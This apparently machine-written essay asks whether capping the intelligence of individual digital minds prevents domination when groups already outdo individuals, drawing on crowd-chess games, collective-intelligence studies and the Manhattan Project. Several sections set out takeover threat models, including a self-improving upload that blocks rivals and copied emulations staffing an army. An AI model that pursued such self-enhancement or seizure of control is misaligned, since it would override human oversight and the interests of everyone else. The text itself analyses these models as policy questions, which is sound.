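# Capping individual intelligence when organizations already exceed any individual

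## What is a cap on individual minds meant to prevent?

A digital person is a mind that runs on computers and that other people treat as a person, with interests and perhaps rights of its own. Digital persons are hypothetical for now, and writers usually have one of two kinds in mind. An artificial mind is one that engineers design. An emulation, or "upload", is a software copy of the structure and workings of a particular human brain. Much of the older literature concerns emulations, but Saad (2025), in *Analytic Philosophy*, calls progress towards them modest compared with progress in AI and says that they may not be feasible for decades.

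If digital persons arrive, one idea for living safely beside them is an individual cap, which is a legal ceiling on the cognitive capability or computing power of one digital person. This would allow a thousand digital persons to work together as long as each stayed below the ceiling. A group limit is a legal ceiling on several minds counted together, so the same thousand could exceed it even if each alone were well below it.

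Nobody proposes a ceiling on the intelligence of human beings, because biology already supplies one. A brain has to fit in a skull, and its neurons can fire only so fast. A digital person has neither constraint. Her owner, her employer or she herself could move her to faster hardware or give her more hardware to think with. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), puts the components of a digital mind at about ten million times the speed of neurons. An emulation of a brain wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster than the original, since a brain does far more at once than a processor does, but the room for improvement is large.

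Digital persons also differ from humans in how they multiply. A human couple can produce about one child a year, and each child takes about 15 years to grow up. A copy of a digital person is an adult from the start, with all the skills of the original. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, estimated that a population of uploads might double in days or less. Most of the problems with an individual cap arise because it limits how far each mind can be enlarged but not how many copies can be made.

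### The mind that outgrows everyone else

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described the standard form of the danger a cap is meant to prevent, which he called a take-over by a transcending upload. He supposes that uploads come before human-level artificial intelligence. An upload keeps the memories, skills and values of the human it came from, but it is much easier to improve than a brain, because someone can run it faster, add computing resources or streamline its architecture. Past a certain point, the upload is good enough at this kind of engineering to find the next improvement itself, and each smarter version is better at designing its successor.

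If the process is sudden, one upload reaches superhuman intelligence while everybody else remains at a roughly human level. It can then invent technologies that nobody else has and, if it wants, stop anyone else from uploading. The world may then reflect the preferences of a single egoistical mind. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes much the same scenario, in which an emulation discovers how to enhance its own intelligence, uses the gain to enhance it further, and imposes objectionable values on the future.

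Bostrom's scenario depends on several conditions all holding. Each improvement has to make further improvement easier, the upload has to improve faster than rivals can catch up, and it has to want to stop others from following. A cap can't change that last condition, since a mind of ordinary intelligence can still be selfish. But the upload is dangerous because it is so far ahead of everyone who might resist it, and a cap is meant to prevent that lead by holding every mind to a common ceiling.

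Bostrom doesn't say at what "certain point" the feedback loop begins, and nobody has measured it. The cautious guess is to put the ceiling at about human level. This assumes that a mind of human ability could not redesign itself into something much greater, and that assumption depends heavily on the mind working alone.

A cap also addresses only one of two worries about emulations. Shulman distinguishes Bostrom's takeover scenario from a slower danger, in which unrestrained competition among emulations eliminates happiness, humor and perhaps conscious experience because none of them is profitable. Copying alone can drive that competition, so a world of billions of human-level emulations, each working without rest for subsistence pay, would comply with an individual cap.

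### Three ways of exceeding a human

"More intelligent than a human" can mean several things, and the case for a cap depends on which of them the cap would limit. Bostrom's book distinguishes three.

Speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, gives the example of programming an operating system in one minute, which no number of people could do together.

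A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general domains. The closest thing today is a company that designs every part of a smartphone. No single engineer could do that, but the job can be divided into pieces that single engineers can handle. Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than present human groups, so the company has collective intelligence but not collective superintelligence.

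Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. The AISafety.info article illustrates this with Einstein, arguing that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity. This is a guess about a counterfactual, and any reasonable cap would have allowed Einstein's intelligence, since he was human. Still, the example conveys the idea that some thoughts can't be reached by adding more people.

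A cap on individual minds can in principle cover speed and quality, since both are properties of one mind. It does not cover collective superintelligence, which by definition belongs to the system as a whole, even if every member is quite ordinary.

### Proposals for holding a mind at human level

The most concrete proposal applies only to machines. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. The paper calls an AI "artificially stupid" at a task when its designers have deliberately limited it to match human ability. There is a precedent in video games, where programmers make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot because an opponent with perfect aim is no fun to play against.

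They recommend slowing the machine's access to its memory and restricting its working memory to two or three items, to imitate the limits psychologists find in people. They would also make it take longer, as humans do, over decisions with more possible outcomes. They consider more than 10 Gb of storage unsafe because the machine could then keep an offline copy of Wikipedia and always have human knowledge available. In software, they would forbid it to rewrite its own code and would build in selected human biases. These include the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating what a project will take, because it might cause the machine's plans for a takeover to fail.

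Some of this is hard to take seriously as engineering, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that it may be impossible to build a machine that works under such constraints and is still generally intelligent. Their other concession matters more for any law. They say a limit on operations per second would not be enough, because nothing guarantees that the brain's own methods are efficient, and a better-designed mind could do more with the same number of operations. A cap on computing power, which is easier to measure than capability, could therefore fail to limit capability, which is what matters.

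The figures would not carry over to emulations either. Trazzi and Yampolskiy estimate that the brain could store between 10<sup>12</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> bits, and even the low end of that range is more than ten times their safe maximum of 10 Gb. They suggest that a machine might store what it knows far more concisely than a brain does, but an emulation is a copy of a brain, so it would not fit within that limit.

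They quote Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence alongside those of speed and quality superintelligence, but propose limits only against the last two, using hardware for speed and software for quality. More important for the present question, they don't limit how many such machines there may be or what the machines may do together. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020), which restates artificial stupidity as one paradigm within AI safety, has the same omission. It sorts AI systems into those no more capable than an average human and those that are superintelligent, without accounting for the possibility that many systems of the first kind could together be superintelligent. Other suggestions in AI policy would also limit only single systems, by capping the computation used to train a neural network or the speed at which it may run.

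No worked-out legal scheme of this kind appears to exist for digital persons. The closest is a set of tentative principles in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023). Bostrom and Shulman hold that freedom of thought, speech and reproduction would need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities in those areas, much as campaign finance law may restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations. They would regulate copying, and they list restrictions on certain kinds of mental modification among possible safeguards. But they propose no ceiling on intelligence, and they want superintelligent digital minds to exist, thrive and play a major role in shaping the future. Bostrom was blunter about outright prohibition in his earlier paper, where he described a static society that banned individual experimentation and enhancement as a "fossilized world" and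 undesirable in itself.

Others would rather not create digital persons at all. The essay *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* argues that prevention, though difficult, would be much easier to design and carry out than rules for protecting digital minds or integrating them into society. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, takes a similar position. The forum post *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* quotes its declaration that AI systems must not receive legal personhood and that nobody should design them to deserve it. A cap on digital persons would be relevant only if prevention failed or people decided against it.

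### The objection

Firms, states and research communities already do things that no individual can, and nobody had to enlarge a single brain to get them. This suggests an argument against the individual cap:

1. Groups of minds that are each under the cap can reach capabilities above the cap.
2. Those capabilities can do the harm that the cap was meant to prevent.
3. So a cap on individuals alone does not prevent that harm.

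If the cap sits at about human level, the first premise is hardly in dispute, because some groups, such as the phone company, plainly exceed the cap at some tasks. One can still argue about how far groups can exceed it, and at which tasks.

The second premise is the contested one. In its favor, Bostrom's upload uses its intelligence to improve a mind and later to invent technologies. Both are research, which people do in groups. Shulman adds that emulations make it easier than one might expect for a single power to take control of the world, because copies of one saved and trusted mind could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force. (He calls groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims "superorganisms".) No copy would need to be cleverer than the human it came from. Bostrom and Shulman also point out that whoever can mass-produce minds that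 reliably support a cause can overwhelm a system of one person, one vote. Strictly speaking, this case falls outside the objection, because the extra voters add numbers and no new capability, but it is still a route to domination that an individual cap leaves open.

The second premise holds only if the capabilities that groups demonstrably have are the same ones that would let a mind overpower the rest. A defender of the cap can deny this and say that groups cannot match a larger mind in the capabilities that matter. Groups do well at work that their members can divide up and do at the same time. If seizing control depends on speed, or on an insight that no committee of ordinary minds would have, then a large organization of capped persons is less dangerous than one uncapped person, and the cap has removed the greater danger.

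Bostrom's own account complicates this reply. *Superintelligence 5* summarizes him as saying that the three forms of superintelligence are directly good at different tasks but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others. A big enough organization of capped minds might therefore design a mind that the cap forbids. Switching that mind on would be a crime under the cap, whereas the objection as stated is about harm that groups could do while obeying it. The difference may matter little in practice if the organization is stronger than the police.

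The other reply accepts the conclusion but holds that a cap can help without being sufficient. *Superintelligence 13*, a later installment of the same reading group, says that limiting an AI's capabilities is like slowing down AI research, in that it is useful in the short term while people look for something better but is not itself a solution. It adds, while allowing that this may be too pessimistic, that a restrained AI could be overtaken by an unrestrained one as soon as somebody else is less careful. A digital person who obeys the cap could likewise be overtaken by a lone upload in a country without a cap, or by a nearby company of a million capped persons.

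## At which tasks do organizations beat the best individual?

The objection to capping individual intelligence assumes that groups of ordinary minds can do what no single mind can. The phone company is a convenient example because its work is easy to divide. Plenty of other work is harder to divide, and some of it may matter more to a mind that wants to overpower everyone else.

### Work that divides and work that does not

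The clearest attempt to sort tasks this way is Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI safety. According to the entry, corporations are far better than any human at parallel tasks, which many workers can divide up and do at the same time. For example, Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone. On tasks that don't divide well, corporations range from worse than an ordinary person to about equal to a very good one.

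The board game Go is the example of the second kind. If a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go match in 2010, it would probably not have played much better than its strongest employee, and it would have lost to the world champion. Somebody has to judge the whole position before each move, and a thousand weaker players who each study a corner of the board can't match one person who understands all of it.

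The year matters in this example because a few years later the company DeepMind surpassed every human at Go by building a program, AlphaGo, to play it. Writing a program is engineering work, which can be divided among many people. An organization that is no better at a task than its best member can therefore sometimes get around this limit by building something that does the task. This is a small version of what Bostrom calls indirect reach.

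Arbital puts corporate strategy, like Go, among the tasks at which groups don't beat the best individual. According to Arbital, corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee and often worse than their chief executive. One reason is that nobody knows how to combine many people's strategic judgment into something better than the best individual's. Another is that the people in charge have their own interests. For example, an executive may reject a profitable plan because she could be personally liable if it fails.

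This seems plausible, but it rests on judgment and examples, with no measurements behind it.

Hindsight can also easily distort this comparison. A company with fifty thousand employees will nearly always contain someone who favored the plan that would have worked, but that person looks like the smartest employee only afterwards. In principle, an organization can always match its best member by letting that member decide, but it is hard to know in advance who that is.

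A corporation has no basic speed advantage over the people in it, because ten people who each need an hour to understand a problem can't understand it in six minutes by working together.

### The corporation as an agent

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Kuipers argues that corporations are intelligent agents in their own right and already share the world with us. He uses a textbook AI definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. A corporation has goals, makes plans and spends resources to carry them out. It keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos and most of it in the heads of its staff, and it draws conclusions partly through set business procedures. Philosophers use the term "group agent" for an organization that can be described as having its own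 beliefs and aims.

His best evidence that a large corporation is distinct from even its most powerful member is that Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. If Apple and Jobs had been the same agent, this would have been impossible.

That doesn't mean Apple was the better thinker of the two, and Kuipers calls the firing unwise. He also says that corporations lack imagination, meaning the ability to envision something that doesn't exist yet, and that individual humans are far better at innovative design. This is compatible with the Boeing example because the two claims concern different parts of the job. One person may have the idea for a product that takes thousands of people to work out in detail and build.

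So Kuipers and Arbital disagree less about intelligence than they seem to. Kuipers adds an account of how corporations become powerful without being especially clever. They don't die of old age, so their wealth can compound for many decades. He says the largest negotiate with sovereign states as peers, and are weaker than a few of them but stronger than most. An organization of capped digital persons could gain power this way too. But a single digital person might not age either, so her savings could compound for just as long. The organization would then lack one of the main advantages that a corporation has over a human.

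### Crowds against chess champions

Chess is a good test of work that is hard to divide, because one bad move can ruin forty good ones. Its champions' strength is also well known, and several have played single games against very large crowds.

On June 21, 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov began a game on Microsoft's website against "the World", meaning anyone who cared to vote. The World played Black and had 24 hours to answer each of his moves, playing whichever move got the most votes. Four strong players aged 14 to 19 served as coaches and published recommendations. Microsoft (1999) counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries over the course of the game. It ended in October, when the World voted to resign at move 62, with 51 percent in favor.

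Most of these people contributed little analysis. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999), whose co-author Marko had edited the World's discussions as a volunteer, estimates that a typical move drew about 5,000 votes and that 90 to 95 percent of voters saw only the coaches' suggestions. The serious analysis came from a core of ten to twenty regulars on the game's bulletin board.

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the result was still remarkable. In *Kasparov versus the World*, he argues that the World played better than any of its members could have, and he gives much of the credit to one of the coaches, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush. She collected the best ideas from the bulletin board and from outside grandmasters, and she kept a public tree of possible moves and replies so that volunteers didn't waste time on lines somebody had already refuted. From move 10 to move 50, the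 World played her recommendation every time. Kasparov said afterwards that he often couldn't tell who was winning.

Then the coordination broke down. At move 51 an inferior move narrowly won the vote, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. Microsoft said this was impossible, so one member of the World cast 5 percent of a later vote by himself to show that it could be done. According to Marko and Haworth, analysis after the game suggested that the World could still have drawn at move 54, but it chose a losing move. At move 58 an email reached Krush late, her advice was posted late, and the voters picked a move that the regulars knew would lose quickly.

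People disagree about how much of the World's strength came from its numbers. A tournament player who commented on Nielsen's essay argues that the format removed much of Kasparov's usual advantage, because with a day for each move, anyone can look up openings in books and try out variations on a real board. He would have bet on three good grandmasters analyzing together against Kasparov, and he thinks the thousands of other voters mattered only because they followed good advice. Silly votes did little harm because they were spread among the roughly thirty possible moves in a typical position. Nielsen replies that Kasparov also had advisers and strong chess programs.

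The commenter also says Kasparov was rated only about 150 points above Alexander Khalifman, one of the grandmasters who helped the World. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 150 points lower is expected to score about 30 percent of the points. A close game therefore doesn't show that the crowd played much better than its best members would have alone, though it probably played somewhat better.

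A crowd did better in 2025 against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player. Chess.com ran the game under a similar rule, with the crowd voting on each move and each side having 24 hours to move. LatestLY (2025) reported that the site had expected Carlsen to win by a wide margin, but the World forced a draw after 32 moves. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the game had more than 143,000 players and 508,000 votes over six weeks, or about 16,000 votes a move. Five coaches advised the crowd. The back-row pieces started in a randomized arrangement, so standard opening books were much less useful than they had been in 1999.

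On move five, the voters nearly made a disastrous mistake. A bishop move that would have lost a piece got 35 percent of the vote, only 700 votes fewer than the move that won the vote. Bad votes are harmless when they are scattered among thirty moves, but many people will choose the same bad move if it looks natural.

The champion won most other games of this kind. Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd before Kasparov's game, and Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024 and that Carlsen beat a team from his home country in 2014. Carlsen also drew an online game against a crowd in 2002, when he was eleven. These results suggest that having tens of thousands of people helps less at chess than at designing airliners.

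### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

Other researchers have studied whether some groups are generally smarter than others. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists attribute to a general factor called *g*. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups, which they called *c*.

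In one study, 40 groups of three people worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments, negotiated over limited resources, and finally played checkers as a group against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in their scores. That factor also predicted how well they played checkers, with a correlation of 0.52, or about a quarter of the variation between groups. The average intelligence of the members and the intelligence of the smartest member each predicted almost none of that variation.

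The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design problem. Intelligence predicted the results of 63 people who did the problem alone, with a correlation of 0.33, but the average intelligence of a group's members did not significantly predict the group's result. Groups scored higher on *c* when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when no one dominated the conversation.

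If this is right, a law capping each member's intelligence would do little to limit the group's performance, which would depend mainly on how its members worked together.

But researchers outside the original team have found less support for the finding. Credé and Howardson reanalyzed six samples and concluded that the data did not support a general factor of much importance. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, then reviewed 19 samples with 1,359 groups. They found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed partly or completely. Across the studies that tested it, *c* correlated with performance on a separate task at only 0.26, which accounts for about 7 percent of the variation. The correlation for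 members' average intelligence was 0.06, but that figure came from just five samples, and earlier reviews of other research on groups had found 0.28.

The largest analysis supporting a single factor of collective intelligence is *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which covers 22 studies and 1,356 groups. In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) object that it included only the team's own studies and left out published work by others, most of which disagreed. In their own experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fit the data better than one. They also cite experiments by Bates and Gupta in which the members' average intelligence accounted for around 80 percent of the differences between groups. Woolley, who supports the single factor, now has a more complicated model. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*,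 Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) find that a hierarchy with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning, fits the data well.

If Bates and Gupta are closer to the truth, capping members' intelligence would also limit small groups somewhat. Neither side's results can be applied to a company of thousands, since the groups had at most six members and worked together for a few hours. The results also don't show whether a group beats its best member. A correlation compares groups with one another, so it could be the same even if every group in a study did worse than its smartest member.

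### Teams in science

Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007), in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, examined millions of papers and patents and found that research was shifting from single authors to teams in nearly all fields, and that the teams' work received more citations. This fits the idea that organizations are better at research, but the evidence is limited because nobody gave the same problems to the teams' best members working alone. Teams' work may receive more citations because more people publicize it, or because teams take on different problems, such as those that need expensive equipment.

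Citations can also show what kind of work a team does. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) used the disruption index, which counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it but not the older work it built on, because it seems to have replaced that work. If later papers cite both, the index counts the paper as developing an existing line of research. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) summarizes their results, which covered 65 million papers, patents and software products. Teams of three or fewer more often produced disruptive work, while large teams more often developed existing lines of work. Small teams and single authors also tended to draw on older and less popular ideas, and large teams on recent and prominent ones.

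Critics have since argued that the index depends on how many references a paper lists. A paper with more references looks less disruptive because later papers that cite it are more likely to cite one of its references too. Using an alternative measure, the critics found that large teams are more disruptive than small ones. In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) reply that the alternative measure misclassifies developing work as disruptive and is itself sensitive to the number of references. They report that larger teams are still more likely to produce strongly developing work after controlling for that number. Wu led the original study, so he is defending his own result, and the dispute is probably not over.

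Even if the original result holds, it seems to give defenders of the cap little reason to hope that a big organization of capped minds would be slow to find the kind of new idea that leads to a much better mind. A large organization can split into hundreds of small teams, let each pursue its own odd idea, and assign a large team to whatever works.

### Forecasts and strategy

People can pool their forecasts in a prediction market, where they bet on whether something will happen and the price serves as a combined estimate of its probability. According to Arbital, a few companies have run such markets among their own staff, and with enough participants these may be the rare cases in which a corporation's estimates are better than those of the individuals in it. Few companies run them, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers.

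Experiments outside companies also favor groups. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, researchers randomly assigned volunteers to forecast world events alone or in teams, and the teams were more accurate on average. This result compares typical teams with typical individuals, so it doesn't show that a team beats its own best forecaster.

The methods that work for forecasts don't transfer easily to strategy. Forecasts are numbers, so they are easy to combine, and people soon learn who was right. The parts of a strategy have to fit together, so the average of two good plans may be a bad one. A company that follows one plan also seldom learns how the other would have turned out.

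### A standard based on whole research fields

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses large organizations to define artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. The paper defines AGI as a system about as capable as the median human at most cognitive tasks.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment in which tens of thousands of experts, about as many as work in a whole specialized research field or a large corporation, coordinate well on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI must reliably do better than the experts would, perhaps ten times faster. With ten thousand experts, that means beating 100,000 years of expert work in about one year.

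The experts are limited to 2010 technology because, with enough time and modern tools, they could build an ASI and have it solve the problem, just as a company can win at Go by building a program instead of employing a champion. Without this limit, no system could ever count as better than human groups.

According to a footnote in the paper, the human side may use whatever works best, "via the best individual or an optimally-sized group". Genewein and colleagues thus allow for problems on which the best of ten thousand experts does better alone than any group of them would.

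The definition leaves a wide gap between AGI and ASI, and a large organization of capped digital persons could fall anywhere in it. The organization could do in a year what no individual could do in a lifetime and still not count as superintelligent, because it would also have to excel at the tasks where extra members help least. The paper doesn't rule out that such an organization could qualify, and it doesn't distinguish a single superior mind from a large group of ordinary ones. It lists large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes to ASI, and it allows a single ASI to consist of millions of instances.

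The objection's premise is therefore true for some tasks and doubtful for others. The table compares an organization with the best individual at each kind of task, where "neither" means the evidence shows no clear advantage.

| Type of task | Example | Who has the advantage? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that divides into many parts | Designing an airliner | The organization, by a wide margin | Arbital's example; hardly disputed |
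| Developing an established line of research | Extending a recent discovery | Probably the organization | Citation data, which do not compare teams with their best members |
| Starting a new line of research | A paper that displaces earlier work | Neither; small teams may do better than large ones | Citation data; Lin and colleagues defend the finding against critics |
| Envisioning a new product | Jobs's designs at Apple | The best member | Kuipers's judgment |
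| Forecasting | Probabilities of world events | Neither; teams beat the average individual | The Good Judgment Project |
| Slow games of skill | Chess at a day per move | Neither; crowds play near champion level but have not won | The games described above |
| Strategy | Deciding what a company should do | Often the best member | Arbital's judgment, without measurements |
| Work that depends on quick thinking | Reacting to a sudden event | The best member | Adding people does not make anyone think faster |
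| Short puzzles in small groups | Visual puzzles, brainstorming | Neither | Woolley and colleagues compared groups with other groups |

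## How did human power grow while the human brain stayed the same?

In a sense, people have always lived under a cap on individual intelligence. The group of humans that left Africa about 60,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours. Some genetic change has happened since, and we can't test how intelligent those people were, but hardly anyone thinks better brains are why we can build airliners and they couldn't. What people can do together has grown enormously over that time. This makes human history the closest thing we have to a trial of such a cap, though it has no control group, because no enlarged mind has existed for comparison.

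### Knowledge that no single person has

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, explain the growth of human power by comparing a society to a brain. They argue that new tools and ideas arise when many people copy, alter and combine what others know. In their view, this doesn't require a genius, just as a thought doesn't require one particular neuron.

Each generation learns what the last one knew and adds a little. After enough generations, nobody could recreate the world they live in within a lifetime. People can pass on a technique without understanding why it works. Intelligence is a poor substitute for this inherited knowledge. Muthukrishna and Henrich point to the many explorers who failed to survive in places where they lacked the local know-how.

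The additions are often smaller than they look. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Some additions are accidents, as when Charles Goodyear let rubber touch a hot stove and found that it became tougher. Others combine existing ideas. Darwin and Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, and both had read Malthus and traveled among islands.

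Muthukrishna and Henrich extend this account even to Einstein, the standard example of a mind that no crowd could replace. At the patent office he evaluated devices for synchronizing clocks, and he later used the synchronization of time in his thought experiments. In LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna writes, "To be an innovator, it's better to be social rather than smart." But many other people examined patents without discovering relativity, so exposure to the right ideas can't have been enough. Muthukrishna and Henrich also acknowledge that they rely on case studies, because nobody has analyzed a random sample of innovations.

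Accumulated knowledge eventually exceeds what one person can remember. César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies economies, calls the most knowledge and know-how one person can hold a "personbyte". The term is a way of thinking about the limit, which no one has measured. A product that takes more than one personbyte to make requires several people who know different things, and a product that takes more than a firm can hold requires a network of firms.

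In these terms, a cap on individual intelligence limits the size of a personbyte but not how many personbytes a group can combine. With a lower cap, building an airliner would take more engineers, and they would spend more of their time explaining things to one another. Specialization also makes each engineer more skilled at her own part, because someone who practices one craft all day gets further with it than someone who has to master ten.

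Writing reduces how much people have to remember. A mathematician can check the fortieth step of a proof on paper without holding the first thirty-nine in her head. Writing, printing and the internet also let people copy ideas more accurately and from farther away. Instruments provide information that extra thinking can't. Nobody could have worked out what bacteria look like without a microscope. None of these inventions requires a larger brain, and one person's invention can serve millions of others.

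### Do more people keep more knowledge?

Henrich proposed a simple model in 2004 of why a larger population might have more complex technology. Suppose every learner copies the most skilled person she can find. Copying is imperfect, so the average learner ends up worse than that person by some amount α. But results vary, and in a large enough group somebody will have a good idea or a lucky accident and end up better. Let β measure how widely the results are spread, and let N be the number of learners. With the probability distribution that Henrich chose, the best skill in the group changes in each generation by an average of

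β ln N − α

where ln is the natural logarithm. Skill therefore grows if N is above e<sup>α/β</sup> and declines if N is below it. For a craft where α is five times β, the break-even population is about 150. For a harder craft where α is seven times β, it is about 1,100. A small group can lose a difficult craft although its members are as clever as anyone else.

Because the gain per generation grows with the logarithm of population size, each additional person adds less. A population has to become 2.7 times as large to raise the gain by one β. More accurate copying, which lowers α, may be an easier way to get the same increase.

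Kline and Boyd tested the idea in 2010 by counting the kinds of fishing tools, and the parts in each tool, that ten groups of Pacific islanders had when Europeans first arrived. A stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part and a baited bamboo crab trap as 16, according to the science journalist Ridley. The larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tools, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had about 250 times as many people but between five and six times as many kinds of tools. Islands in closer contact with others also tended to have more complex tools.

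Ten groups is a small sample. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, point out that larger societies have more specialists, which Kline and Boyd didn't control for. A big island may have better canoes because it can support full-time canoe builders, not because it is more likely to produce an unusually gifted learner.

Other tests have given mixed results. A 2013 study of 40 small farming and herding societies, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that population accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent of the variation in the tools' total number of parts. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts toolkits better than population does, perhaps because people make more specialized tools where a failed hunt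 is more dangerous. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population against at least one rival explanation, and only two supported an effect of population.

Henrich designed his model to explain the case of Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and the archaeologist Rhys Jones believed that its people slowly lost skills afterwards. Henrich proposed that too few learners remained to keep the harder crafts going.

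Vaesen and colleagues reply that the only artifact the Tasmanians are known to have given up is the bone point, probably about 4,000 years ago. Making one only requires breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making seaworthy bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and when simulated learners do the same, the effect of population on skill disappears. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes found in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014) that the effect also depends heavily on how one defines complexity. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues defended the population models in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), a letter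 to the journal that had published the criticism.

Experimenters have tested the effect of group size in the laboratory, where they can control it. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2013) had 100 participants learn to recreate a picture in image-editing software over ten "generations", each of which learned from the one before. Skill improved steadily over the generations when participants could learn from five predecessors, but not when they could learn from only one. By the last generation, everyone with five predecessors to learn from was better than everyone with one. Participants with five copied mostly from the best but also borrowed from the next best. In a second experiment, the first generation was trained to be expert at tying knots, and the skill decayed faster when each learner had only one predecessor to learn from.

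Derex and colleagues (2013) put 366 men into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game in which they designed arrowheads, an easy task, and fishing nets, a hard one. The larger groups were better at keeping both skills and improved on existing designs more often.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reported the opposite result from a later experiment, in which 543 people built paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four predecessors. Of these groups, only those who saw one predecessor's planes improved their flight distances over the generations, and people who kept trying alone improved about as much. Participants who saw more planes had better ones available but didn't copy them selectively, possibly because they couldn't keep track of so many. This suggests that access to more minds helps only if people can tell whom to copy.

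All of these experiments compress generations into short sessions with one or two tasks. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 review of such methods, defends this kind of simplification as a way of isolating one variable, but we can't use the results to estimate how large the effect would be in a real society.

The dispute over Tasmania matters little for the individual cap. Both sides are trying to explain how technology changed among people with much the same brains, and specialization would get a group past the limits of its members just as well as lucky learners would. The dispute matters more for a group limit, because if a group's capability depends on division of labor and on who learns from whom, counting its members is a poor way to measure that capability.

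### Half a million ordinary brains and a bomb

The growth of human power is an objection to capping individual intelligence because groups of unenhanced people can create catastrophic capabilities as well as useful inventions such as canoes and light bulbs. The Manhattan Project, for example, quickly built the first atomic bombs.

In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) used a once-secret personnel report to work out the project's size. In 1942 the project was little more than theory on paper. Twenty-two months later it had 125,310 employees, its peak. People came and went constantly, so the total was much higher. Wellerstein estimates that it took about 485,000 people, roughly one American in 250, to make the bombs used in August 1945. The effort took about three years from when the army took charge, and the two bombs killed more than 100,000 people.

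Many of these half a million people poured concrete or ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and most weren't hired for intellectual work. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, never had more than a couple of thousand staff. An organization of digital persons would also need people or machines to do its physical work. Most members of the project didn't need to know its purpose, either. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, only project officials and top scientists knew what they were making.

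The project also stayed hidden from the public until President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how astonished Americans were to learn of a secret operation with a labor force comparable to that of their car industry. This gives us reason to doubt that a dangerous group would be easier to notice than a dangerous individual.

The laboratory's staff included some of the best physicists alive. A cap at the average person's level would have excluded them and might well have delayed the bomb. But a cap at the top of the human range would have allowed all of them, and a lower cap would be hard to justify for emulations of people who were already above it.

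The example is weaker evidence about domination, which the cap is mainly meant to prevent. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, after a project that Wellerstein says may have employed about 600,000 people. Spies had given the Soviets American knowledge, and the American explosions had shown that a bomb was possible.

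### Why digital persons might not repeat this history

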